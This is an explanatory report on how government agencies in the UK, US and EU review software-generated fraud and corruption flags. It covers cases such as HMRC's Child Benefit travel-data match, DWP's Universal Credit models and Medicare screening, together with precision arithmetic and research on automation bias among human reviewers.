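# Human review of automated fraud and corruption flags in public administration

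## What a flag is and where people enter the process

Governments use software to search for fraud and corruption in the benefits and medical bills they pay, the taxes they collect and the contracts they sign. The software marks some cases as suspicious. Each mark is called a flag, or red flag, and the official who decides what to do about it is the reviewer. Reviewers can accept a flag, which means acting on it, or dismiss it, which means closing the case without action.

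Agencies use software mainly because of the volume of cases. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families, and may hear nothing more from a family after its first claim until the child turns 16. No staff could reread all those files every year. But a wrong flag can stop a family's income, so agencies commonly promise that a person will make the decision. How well this protects families depends on when in the process that person reviews the case, and on whether payments have already stopped by then.

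### Error, fraud and corruption

The software looks for irregular cases, meaning payments, tax returns or contracts that break the rules, whether or not anyone intended it. Intent separates fraud from error. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026), in *Fraud and error in the benefit system*, sorts the incorrect benefit payments it finds in Great Britain into three classes. A case is fraud if the claimant gave false or incomplete information or failed to report a change, could reasonably have known that it mattered, and there is evidence or suspicion of intent. Claimant error covers the same failures without any suspicion of intent. Official error is a mistake by the government.

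A database record looks the same whether a mother forgot to report a new job or hid it, so a person has to find out which happened.

In many official counts, though not all, most irregular cases are not classed as fraud. The European Commission's *37th Annual Report on the protection of the European Union's financial interests* (2026) lists 13,010 irregularities for 2025, of which 986, about 8%, are labelled fraudulent. In the United States, the *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, traces 77% of Medicaid's improper payments to insufficient documentation. Missing documents are not evidence of fraud, but they are only weak evidence of innocence because they could have revealed it. The US legal definition of improper payments is also broad. According to *Improper Payments*, a review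 by GAO, the auditors who work for the US Congress, it includes underpayments, and agencies must also count any payment with too little documentation to judge.

British benefit figures show the opposite, at least by money. In the year to March 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions put fraud at 2.2% of benefit spending, claimant error at 0.6% and official error at 0.4%. But these statistics can count a case as fraud on suspicion alone. According to the department's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), its statisticians assume fraud when a claimant loses a claim after failing to send evidence required by a check. They recently began to remove that assumption for people who came back and supplied the evidence, which cut the previous year's fraud figure for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, by £130 million. The proportion of overpayments due to fraud also varies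 widely between benefits. Fraud makes up £5.4 billion of the £6.7 billion overpaid in Universal Credit, but rounds to zero in the £230 million overpaid in State Pension.

A claimant who invents a child, a trader who hides income or a clinic that bills for treatment it never gave deceives the state from outside. Corruption requires an insider, an official who misuses a public position, often with an outside partner, for instance by steering a contract to a relative's firm. The EU's new anti-corruption directive, published in May 2026, covers more than bribery, according to eucrim's *Directive on combatting corruption adopted and published*. The European Parliament's *Parliament greenlights EU anti-corruption rules* lists misappropriation, trading in influence and illicit enrichment among the offences.

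The office that pays a benefit can check a flag on a claimant, but the office that awarded a contract is a poor judge of a flag on that contract, because the reviewer may be the culprit or the culprit's colleague. Contract flags therefore often go to outside auditors, as Brazil's procurement alerts do.

### Rules, matches and scores

Flagging software comes in three kinds. Fixed-rule software flags every case that meets a condition someone wrote in advance, such as two bills for the same operation on the same patient or a tender with a single bidder. Data matching compares records from different places and flags cases where they disagree. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) describes a Dutch system of the mid-2000s that compared a home's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there.

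A learned risk score is based on past cases rather than a condition someone has written. Analysts feed a program cases whose outcomes are on record, and the program works out which features went together with fraud. It then gives each new case a number, and a case that scores above a threshold chosen by the agency becomes a flag. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the Department for Work and Pensions has used such a model since around 2022 to pick out suspicious requests for an advance, money that new Universal Credit claimants can ask for before their first regular payment.

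Flags often combine rules, record matches and scores, but each gives the reviewer different information. With a rule, the reviewer knows why the case was flagged. A match provides two records, and the reviewer can check whether one is wrong. A score alone gives no reason, so the reviewer has to search the file for one and may not find it.

Suppose an agency pays 10,000 claims and 200 of them are irregular, a base rate of 2%. The software flags 300 claims, of which 120 are irregular. The other 180 are false positives, meaning flagged claims with nothing wrong. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are irregular, is 120 out of 300, or 40%. Recall, the share of irregular claims that the software flagged, is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more of the irregular claims but usually flags more legitimate ones too. An agency can estimate precision from its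 own reviews, if the reviews are sound. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the 80 irregular claims that nobody reviewed.

### One claim from data to appeal

In autumn 2025 HMRC told Simon Pilbrow, a father of two from Staines-upon-Thames, that it had no record of his return from a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023 and had stopped his Child Benefit. The family had flown both ways through Heathrow, according to The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. The process that flagged him is unusually well documented because the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, investigated it and published its findings in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

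HMRC wanted to find parents who had moved abroad but kept claiming Child Benefit. The Home Office, the interior ministry, matched Child Benefit records against the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight. The match had known weaknesses. A passenger who cancelled at the last minute still appeared to have left, and because the match used only flights, a family that flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned.

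Claimants were flagged if they seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or longer. The match covered the previous 12 months in the 2024 pilot but the previous five years in the full rollout. Nobody had planned this change, and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun. Without it, a 2023 holiday is unlikely to have been flagged in 2025.

The matches then went through a first review, which was less thorough than in the pilot. During the pilot, experienced staff had looked up each match in payroll tax records and dropped people who evidently still had a job in the UK. This removed 12% of matches before anyone received a letter. HMRC had expected to have experienced staff for the rollout too, but got temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The first review kept only simpler checks, such as whether the claimant had died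 or was already under enquiry.

Staff then opened an enquiry and suspended the payments. By October 2025 they had done this to 23,794 families. A claimant had a month to prove residence with return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor. Pilbrow had to fill in a 12-page form; the version for people who had travelled to other European countries had over 70 questions. An official then read the evidence and restored the benefit, asked for more evidence, or ended the claim. The claim also ended if the claimant did not reply within a month.

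A claimant who lost could ask for a mandatory reconsideration, in which HMRC looks again at its own decision, and could then appeal. The number of families judged ineligible fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in late July as HMRC completed reconsiderations, according to figures that its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), sent to a parliamentary committee in September.

By then HMRC had closed around 23,700 cases and confirmed about 14,400 families as eligible, which at face value gives the flags a precision of 39%. In Northern Ireland, where people often fly out and come home over the land border with Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. The true overall precision could be lower than 39%, because families who never answered were presumably counted as ineligible, whatever their reason. It could also be higher, because in the autumn HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility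 by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thought had probably made it easier to pass.

### Three jobs under one phrase

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in a process that software could otherwise finish alone. HMRC's exercise involved many such people. The agency told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making and that staff weighed the evidence and decided on each suspension. Thousands of eligible families still lost their payments. The term hides the problem because it covers three separate jobs.

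One point where people enter the process is the choice of whom to investigate. The reviewer works from records, has not yet spoken to the person concerned, and can dismiss the flag, accept it, or look something up first, as in the payroll check. Modest suspicion justifies accepting the flag, provided that an enquiry places little burden on the person.

Investigating is a different task, in which the official tries to establish what happened and considers the claimant's own account for the first time. The official can ask for documents, call the claimant, question an employer, extend a deadline, or close the file because the claimant's account proves true.

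The last job is deciding on guilt, repayment or penalty, which are separate decisions with different standards of proof. An honest mistake can leave a debt to repay without anyone being guilty. According to the department's methodology note, investigators in a criminal case must gather evidence of fraud beyond reasonable doubt, and a separate prosecuting body considers whether to prosecute. Some people accept a penalty instead of prosecution.

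HMRC stopped payments at the start of this sequence, when staff had only chosen whom to investigate, instead of at the end. The agency defended immediate suspension by citing the pilot, in which 61% of enquiries had ended in a finding of ineligibility. But those enquiries had already been through the payroll check. Once HMRC removed the check, the group facing suspension included many more eligible parents. That autumn, staff ran a simplified version of the check, which led to the automatic reinstatement of payments to 5,327 families by mid-November.

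A flag can harm a person well before anyone makes a decision about them. The effect is small for Universal Credit advances, where a request that the model flags and a reviewer then approves is paid a median of one day later than one that went straight through. Flagged Child Benefit claimants went weeks or months without a payment worth £27.05 a week for a first child at 2026-27 rates. HMRC repaid the arrears to those it cleared, but 7% of the flagged parents were still waiting for their enquiry to end at New Year. A flag about who lives in a household can lead to a home visit from an inspector, and a flagged firm may have its invoices held while an auditor reads them. These effects are not inevitable. Since March 2026, HMRC has given parents a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payments.

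### Two ways to fail, and what goes on file

Review can fail because officials accept bad flags or because they dismiss good ones. The best-known case of accepting bad flags is the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, while Michigan and Australia ran systems that left people very little part in the decision. When officials dismiss a good flag, an irregular payment continues or a rigged contract goes ahead, and nobody complains or appeals. An agency that judges its reviewers by complaints and lost appeals will therefore miss the good flags they dismissed.

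Both kinds of reviewer error can also end up in the data. In its public record of the *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the Department for Work and Pensions describes a program trained on the outcomes of past advances to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. An employee reviews each high-risk request and approves or declines it. The department's fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if the employee declined the request. A referral therefore counts as correct even when the employee turned down an honest claimant, and as a false alarm when the employee approved a fraudulent request.

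The department takes this risk more seriously than many agencies do. It does not tell employees a case's risk score or that the model referred it. It also mixes in a random control sample, which employees review in the same way. The model finds fraud at about three times the rate of random selection. The control sample gives a baseline and some idea of what the model misses, but it cannot show whether the reviewers are right, because their decisions determine what counts as fraud in both groups.

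The fairness test also depends on reviewers' decisions, because it compares how often the model refers people from different groups with how often reviewers then refuse them. The model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but reviewers refused both groups at the same rate. The department took this mismatch as a reason to retrain the model. If reviewers had been harsher on non-UK nationals, the two rates would have matched better and the model would have looked fairer. Zajko describes a broader version of this problem in welfare surveillance, where information gathered by watching a group is used to justify watching it more.

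## Why most flags are wrong and how queues form

HMRC's match of flight records against Child Benefit claims was crude, and a more careful one would have spared many families. But because irregular cases are usually rare, even a program that seldom flags an honest case can raise far more false flags than true ones.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an agency pays 100,000 claims, of which 3%, or 3,000, are irregular. Its software has a recall of 60%, so it flags 1,800 of them and misses 1,200. It also flags 10% of the honest claims, and because there are 97,000 of those, this adds 9,700 wrong flags. The reviewers get 11,500 flags, of which only 1,800 are right, a precision of about 16%.

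Suppose also that the reviewers are good at their job and accept 80% of the true flags but only 10% of the false ones. They accept 1,440 true flags and 970 false ones, 2,410 in all, so 40% of the claims they act on have nothing wrong with them. More than half of the irregular claims also get through, because the software missed 1,200 and the reviewers dismiss another 360.

The agency could raise the threshold. Say the software then catches 40% of the irregular claims and flags 3% of the honest ones, while the reviewers judge as well as before.

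| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| False flags | 9,700 | 2,910 |
| Total flags to review | 11,500 | 4,110 |
| Precision | 16% | 29% |
| Flags that reviewers accept | 2,410 | 1,251 |
| Accepted flags that are false | 970 (40%) | 291 (23%) |
| Irregular claims caught, out of 3,000 | 1,440 | 960 |

The higher threshold saves 6,790 honest claimants from a review and 679 of them from a wrong decision, and it cuts the reviewers' work by almost two thirds. But it lets through 480 irregular claims that reviewers would have caught. The higher threshold looks better if an accepted flag stops people's income, as HMRC's did, than if it only leads to a letter asking for a payslip.

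The general formula is

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the share of honest cases that the software flags. The top of the fraction is the true flags and the bottom is all flags, both as a share of all cases. At the lower threshold this gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.097), or 0.157.

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the software. If 20% of the claims were irregular, the same program at the same threshold would have a precision of 60%. An agency therefore cannot assume that software with a good record elsewhere will be as precise on its own claims. At a base rate of 3% and a recall of 60%, false flags outnumber true ones once the software flags more than about 1.9% of honest claims.

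The example probably overstates how accurate reviewers are. It assumes that they judge as well with 11,500 flags waiting as with 4,110, although a long run of false flags tends to make people less attentive. It also assumes that they have information the software lacks. A reviewer who reads only the same records as the software will often find the same honest claims suspicious, and will accept more than 10% of the false flags.

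### How staff numbers set the threshold

Agencies often start from the number of reviewers they have when setting a threshold, though in principle they would weigh the harm of a false positive against the harm of a missed irregularity. The officials who recheck Universal Credit claims in Britain each finish about one case a day. At that pace, with 220 working days a year, the lower threshold in the example needs 52 reviewers and the higher one needs 19. An agency with 19 reviewers will end up near the higher threshold, even if weighing the harms would favor the lower one.

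At the lower threshold, a queue forms because the 19 reviewers close 4,180 flags a year while 11,500 arrive. After one year, 7,320 flags are waiting, and a new one at the back will wait 21 months. If the reviewers take flags as they arrive, about 650 of the 4,180 they read in a year will be true, compared with about 1,200 if they start with the highest risk scores.

A staff shortage can also override a written rule. Federal guidance in the United States tells states to refer suspected unemployment benefit fraud to the Labor Department's inspector general if it exceeds $10,000 or involves several claimants. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), a reply to the state auditor, the inspector general had fewer than 140 criminal investigators nationwide and had opened more than 190,000 investigative matters, about 1,400 for each investigator.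 The inspector general's office therefore took Michigan cases only above $250,000, unless they were unusual, for example because the suspect worked for the state agency. The auditor objected that Michigan had not referred claims that met the written rule. The agency agreed to return to the $10,000 threshold, although federal officials had recently said at a conference that they would probably turn away anything under $100,000.

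Sometimes the threshold is simply a mistake, as it was when Amsterdam tested a model on welfare applications.

### Universal Credit reviews

Since 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run Targeted Case Reviews, which recheck Universal Credit claims already in payment. DWP uses simple rules to pick out claims with signs of a higher risk of error, and adds some at random. The claimant has two weeks to send evidence, usually online, and then has a telephone interview. DWP can suspend payments to claimants who miss the deadline.

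DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that reviewers had completed 1,149,940 reviews by the end of March 2025 and found something incorrect in 243,600, or 21%. About 906,000 reviews found nothing wrong. The 21% includes people whom DWP had been paying too little, so the share of reviews that uncovered an overpayment is lower. Critics often cite the same 21% figure, which IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* attributes to research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, a group that has criticised DWP's use of such tools.

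The share of claims in which reviewers found errors has fallen as the programme has grown, from 32% of about 24,000 claims in 2022-23 to 24% of 202,000 the next year and 20% of 924,000 in 2024-25. An agency that reviews the most suspicious claims first would expect this, and DWP did expect a fall, from 34% to 24%. But newer reviewers may also find fewer errors. The number of full-time reviewers rose from 946 to 6,061 over the three years, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). From September 2024 the outsourcing company TP, formerly Teleperformance, did some of the reviews because DWP had decided that it could not recruit enough people itself.

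The auditors also compared the 20% with the 24% of claims that DWP finds incorrect when it checks a random sample for its annual statistics. At face value, the targeting did worse than chance. DWP replied, fairly, that the statisticians count any discrepancy of 10p or more while the reviewers look for larger errors. According to DWP's own equality analysis from October 2024, targeting finds more error than random selection, by around 12 percentage points. That gain is consistent with the 20% if only about one in ten random claims is incorrect by the reviewers' standard. The base rate in the precision formula therefore depends heavily on how large a mistake must be to count.

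DWP has a financial reason to accept a low rate. It spent around £358 million on the reviews over the three years, or about £310 each, and estimates that they saved £1,168 million, or about £4,800 for each claim with an error. On those figures, the programme breaks even if one review in 15 finds an error. The savings include an estimate of how long each overpayment would have continued, so the real margin may be smaller. The calculation also leaves out the time and worry of people whose claims were in order, and there will be many more of them. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, a study based on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect the scheme to reach millions of people in the coming years.

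In October 2026 DWP issued its first notice requiring banks to flag accounts that suggest undeclared savings or a long stay abroad. In its announcement, *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, DWP said that "a flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing" and promised 2,000 more anti-fraud specialists for Jobcentres.

DWP may also change how it picks claims for review. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to choose them (Western, 2024, *Universal Credit*). In November 2026 DWP disclosed that it was testing a machine-learning model to do so. Dame Sarah Healey, its most senior civil servant, said that the model would help officials prioritise cases and that DWP would consider alternatives if it did not perform as expected. A spokesperson said that staff would always make the decisions. DWP is keeping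 some of the model's criteria secret. The Administrative Fairness Lab fears that the model could repeat the disproportionate flagging of earlier DWP tools, which it says affected older, disabled and non-UK claimants.

With a fixed number of reviewers, a better model would change who gets reviewed without reducing the number of reviews, and a larger share of them would turn up an error. DWP could measure this by mixing the model's picks with the claims it already selects by simple rules and at random, much as it does for Universal Credit advances.

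### Medicare's daily claims

CMS receives too many claims for people to review each one. Jeneen Iwugo, acting director of its Center for Program Integrity, said that her team of roughly 500 is responsible for 4 to 5 million claims a day, according to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has 'longer leash' to fight fraud now*. That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims per employee per day. Her figure is consistent with the official total for traditional Medicare, where the government pays providers for each service. CMS processes over one billion of these claims a year, or more than 4 million per working day.

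Software therefore screens the claims first. Iwugo said CMS's Fraud Prevention System had about 250 models. By November 2026 another official, Bethany Messick, put the number at more than 300, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The models look for signs such as a sudden jump in billing, an improbable combination of services or an odd geographical pattern, according to CMS testimony to Congress (Brandt, 2026, *Protecting Patients and Safeguarding Taxpayer Dollars*).

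CMS leaves many small decisions to software. In the first eight months of 2025, automated rules denied payment for over 800,000 items or services, according to CMS's *Crushing Fraud* (2025). The denied payments totaled $141 million, or about $176 each, which is too little to pay for much of an investigator's time.

Staff concentrate on providers (the doctors, clinics, laboratories and equipment suppliers that send the bills) because one decision about a provider can settle thousands of claims. Almost 3 million providers and suppliers are enrolled in traditional Medicare. In 2025 CMS investigated 7,701 of them for potential fraud and imposed 537 payment suspensions, according to its annual report, *Crushing Fraud*.

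The most valuable cases go to a "war room" that CMS opened in March 2025. Analysts, investigators, lawyers and law enforcement officers meet there twice a week for three hours and decide on the spot whether to stop payments. By the end of the year they had suspended payments to 249 providers, or about three per meeting. Iwugo said that this had saved almost $2 billion, but the annual report says only that CMS suspended over $1.8 billion. Suspended money is on hold during an investigation, and CMS may still have to pay some of it. CMS later revoked the billing rights of 127 of the 249 providers. The other 122 may include some that it cleared and some that it was still investigating. For a similar Medicaid room, CMS (2026) reports 50 providers and $203 million in the first 88 days.

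These figures do not give the precision of the models' flags, because investigators weigh the alerts before deciding whether to go further. They do show how much the yield depends on which providers CMS investigates. In 2025 as a whole, there were only 7% as many suspensions as investigations, though an investigation can also end in another sanction. In a crackdown on laboratories, CMS investigated 600 and suspended 185, or 31%, according to Becker's Payer's *CMS touts blocking $1.6B in potentially fraudulent Medicare payments* (2026). Brandt reports that, after many reports of hospice fraud in four states, CMS had examined the medical records of 817 hospices by December 2025 and expelled 181 of them from Medicare, or 22%. Both groups presumably had a high base rate of fraud.

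Legal risk, as well as staffing, limits when CMS acts on a flag. Iwugo said that before 2025 the agency would not act if there was "any legal risk", but that it now weighs the risk against the money at stake. She attributed the change to the Trump administration's priorities. CMS thus lowered its bar for acting on a flag without new evidence that the flags had become more reliable.

### Michigan's backlog

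Early in the pandemic, Michigan's unemployment agency received 77 times its normal number of weekly claims. To get payments out, it moved its whole Investigations Division to other work on 28 March 2020 and did not restore the division until 22 May. For most of that period, a programming error also let the agency make first payments on the day claims arrived, before its fraud-screening program had checked them. An outside report later estimated that the agency had paid $2.7 to $2.8 billion to people who were probably impostors, on claims filed between March and October 2020.

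Michigan's unemployment agency received fraud flags faster than its staff could read them. *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, published by Michigan Capitol Confidential, a free-market think tank's news service, reports the state auditor's counts for January 2020 to 8 December 2022. The agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9% of them after a manual review. It also recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed 72.7% of them, partly through rules in its claims software, so officials may never have read some of those cases. About 800,000 investigations were still open.

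These numbers do not quite fit together, since 27.3% of 2.1 million is about 573,000. They would fit if 2.1 million were the number of closed investigations, out of about 2.9 million. Either way, the backlog was hundreds of thousands of investigations. For comparison, the agency paid roughly $39.9 billion on 5.8 million claims between March 2020 and June 2022, according to WXYZ's *'Not effective': Audit criticizes Michigan Unemployment Agency operations during pandemic*.

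The agency had made no payment in nearly 80% of the open cases. The delay did no harm when an impostor had filed the claim, but honest claimants in the same queue had lost their jobs and were still waiting for benefits, some perhaps for more than two years. The agency could not tell which claims were honest until someone reviewed the files. It had also paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims, some of them from people in prison, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023).

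The agency added 30 temporary staff to the division in January 2021 and had nearly 50 by October 2023. At one case a day each, 50 people would need more than 70 years to read 800,000 files. At ten a day, they would need seven years. The agency also opened 7,782 new investigations in 2019 into people suspected of earning money or working while they claimed, and 30,938 in part of 2023. It attributed much of the rise to its own improvements, including more matching of claims against other government databases.

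## When reviewers accept flags they should reject

Software that raises 9,700 false flags along with 1,800 true ones is useful only if reviewers can tell them apart. They can fail to do so because of automation bias, which means following a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A benefits official makes an error of commission by stopping an honest family's payments because the software flagged them, and an error of omission by approving a claim for an invented child because no flag appeared. In fraud work nobody may ever open an unflagged file, so the people who review flags mostly risk errors of commission.

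The idea of automation bias comes from research on aircraft cockpits. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recount in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that pilots in highly automated planes tended to rely on the machine's cues instead of looking for information themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, notes that users of older automated systems made both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks, and that there are also signs of the bias in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis. How strong the bias is and how long it lasts seem to depend on the task, the interface and what the user is accountable for.

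### How a false flag gets through

When the software flags a mother who has claimed correctly, the reviewer may simply trust it. If managers have said that the software catches 60% of irregular claims, the reviewer can easily take this to mean that 60% of flagged claims are irregular, although the true share in the earlier example is only 16%. Before concluding that the mother has probably broken the rules, the reviewer needs further evidence that is at least 5.4 times as common in irregular claims as in honest ones (9,700 honest flagged claims divided by 1,800 irregular ones).

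The evidence a reviewer uses to confirm a flag also has to be new. If the software flagged someone because she changed address twice in a year, and the reviewer then notices the two addresses and finds them odd, the file seems to confirm the flag, but the reviewer has counted the same fact twice.

Effort also affects whether reviewers accept a flag. Checking one means phoning an employer or searching another database, while agreeing with it may take a click. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the human preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely more on automated advice. But where closing a file takes one click and opening an enquiry requires a long form, a tired reviewer will tend to dismiss the flag.

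Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to accept false flags. If a reviewer dismisses a flag and the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, the reviewer's name is on the decision. A reviewer who accepts a false flag looks diligent, and the claimant may never appeal. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions. That probably depends on which decisions they must answer for. An official who must justify every dismissal but no acceptance is accountable, but has a reason to accept flags.

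Finally, the reviewer may have no evidence against the flag. The temporary workers who first reviewed HMRC's Child Benefit matches saw a flight out and no flight back, and their instructions no longer included the payroll check that might have shown the parent at work in Britain. A careful, sceptical reviewer would have made the same mistakes. This isn't automation bias, because nobody ignored contrary evidence, but the family still loses its money and the two failures look identical from outside.

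### Deference to machines and to people

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for deference to algorithms in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants judged teachers. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about that teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, so the experiment found no sign that people give machines special credit.

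The experiment compared two sources of advice, so its finding of "no automation bias" does not show that people resist bad advice. Someone who follows a wrong score and a colleague's wrong memo equally often would also show no automation bias. For claimants whom the software has wrongly flagged, how often reviewers accept the flag matters more than whether they would have accepted the same mistake from a person.

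In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the test and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice mainly when it fits a stereotype about the person. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

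Selective adherence can produce discrimination even when the software is unbiased. Suppose such a program wrongly flags 1,000 native-born claimants and 1,000 immigrants. If reviewers accept 100 of the flags on native-born claimants and 150 of those on immigrants, 50 more honest immigrants than honest natives will face an enquiry. An audit of the program alone would not detect this disparity.

In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants also did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the expert's, and they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used parents' nationality to score them. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also be better than the public at ignoring stereotypes or guessing what a researcher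 hopes to see, and the effect in the second experiment may have been partly chance. The study had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal, so nobody can separate these explanations. If the scandal is the reason, officials might become less alert as memories of it fade.

The researchers warned that it was too early to rule out automation bias in government, since officials might defer more once they are used to such tools. Their study tested one decision about a fictional teacher, which is very different from reviewing hundreds of fraud flags a month.

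Two newer experiments measure how often people follow wrong advice, but they don't compare machines with experts. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) covers 1,592 members of the American public and a smaller group of cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. These percentages are hard to apply to a fraud office because they depend on how often the advice was wrong. If some trials came with correct advice, the public followed more than 9% of the wrong advice. And where advice is mostly right, people have many more chances to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, but fraud flags are often mostly wrong.

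In the other experiment, medical specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that in 67 of 560 assessments, the specialist's first estimate was on the opposite side of a 25% threshold from the AI's, and the second moved to the AI's side. This corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change that 7% but made the resulting errors larger. Time pressure may therefore increase the number of bad flags that reviewers accept by less than older research suggests, though the data were too limited for more than a descriptive comparison.

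### Which wrong advice people follow

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked Dutch police officers where they would go to cut off a fleeing suspect. In a 2021 survey, 124 officers gave 294 answers to scenarios involving a burglary, an ATM robbery or a stabbing. Officers chose between two locations in each scenario, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which location police experience would favor. After an ATM robbery, for example, officers expect the suspects to flee to the highway in a fast car. Some recommendations matched this experience and others went against it, and some came with a short reason.

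Officers trusted the advice more when it matched their own judgement. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in matching advice at about 5.3 on average. They rated conflicting advice 4.7 when it came without a reason and 5.0 when it came with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Officers were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are more prone to confirmation bias, favoring information that supports what they already think, than to automation bias.

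That may be too generous to the officers, since a score of nearly 5 out of 7 for advice that contradicts their own experience shows little scepticism. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so the experiment can show that officers prefer some advice, but not that they catch mistakes. It does suggest that the most dangerous false flags are those on the sort of person the reviewer already expects to cheat, because the reviewer will not give them the second look that a seemingly absurd flag would get. Reviewers form those expectations partly from the flags they have seen before.

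*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a larger experiment on whether human overseers can prevent discrimination by an AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them researchers at the European Commission, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and a game that tested whether they repaid money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done. One group decided alone. Another got advice from a "fair" AI, which left out gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told those with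 the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals took little notice of either system. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more money by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their result as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

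But the generic AI still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals without AI favored women and Germans, while those with the generic AI favored men and discriminated against Italians. Even a small influence from the AI could change the outcome because it always favored the same groups, whereas the professionals' own reasons for disagreeing did not. An agency therefore cannot infer from a high dismissal rate that its reviewers are cancelling out the software's bias. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

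In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interest first when it conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and for feedback on whether its advice had been right, which concern the instructions and information they were given rather than flaws in their thinking.

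### Staff who could see the whole case

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study how real officials responded to wrong scores. County staff take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. From August 2016 a program gave most calls a score from 1 to 20. The score estimated the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home or that someone would call about the child again. If the removal score reached 18, the screen showed the label "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the call. For a while, faulty database queries returned zeros in place of information about the family, which made some scores too high or too low.

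The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Staff investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They had not been told that any score was wrong, so something in the call or the records must have made them doubt the label, and they went to a supervisor to overrule it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues present this as good news about people, and in part it is, but 57% is also well above the 45% of calls that staff investigated overall. Some of that gap may have been justified, because a call that should have scored 17 is still worrying and a call can deserve a visit whatever its score. The 57% is therefore not an error rate, but the label itself may have pushed some families into an investigation.

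Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the underscored families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. For scores that were too high, a clear difference appeared only in the top bracket. Staff would produce this pattern if they worried more about missing a child in danger than about troubling a family. A fraud office with a similar fear of missing fraud may well correct the software's omissions but let many of its false alarms stand.

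According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, three conditions in Allegheny probably helped. Staff could open the original records, where the missing family history was still visible, and they had time to read them. They had also learned the job before the program arrived, and it is unclear whether recruits who have never worked without a score would do as well. The researchers could not test any of this because they only had records of what had happened.

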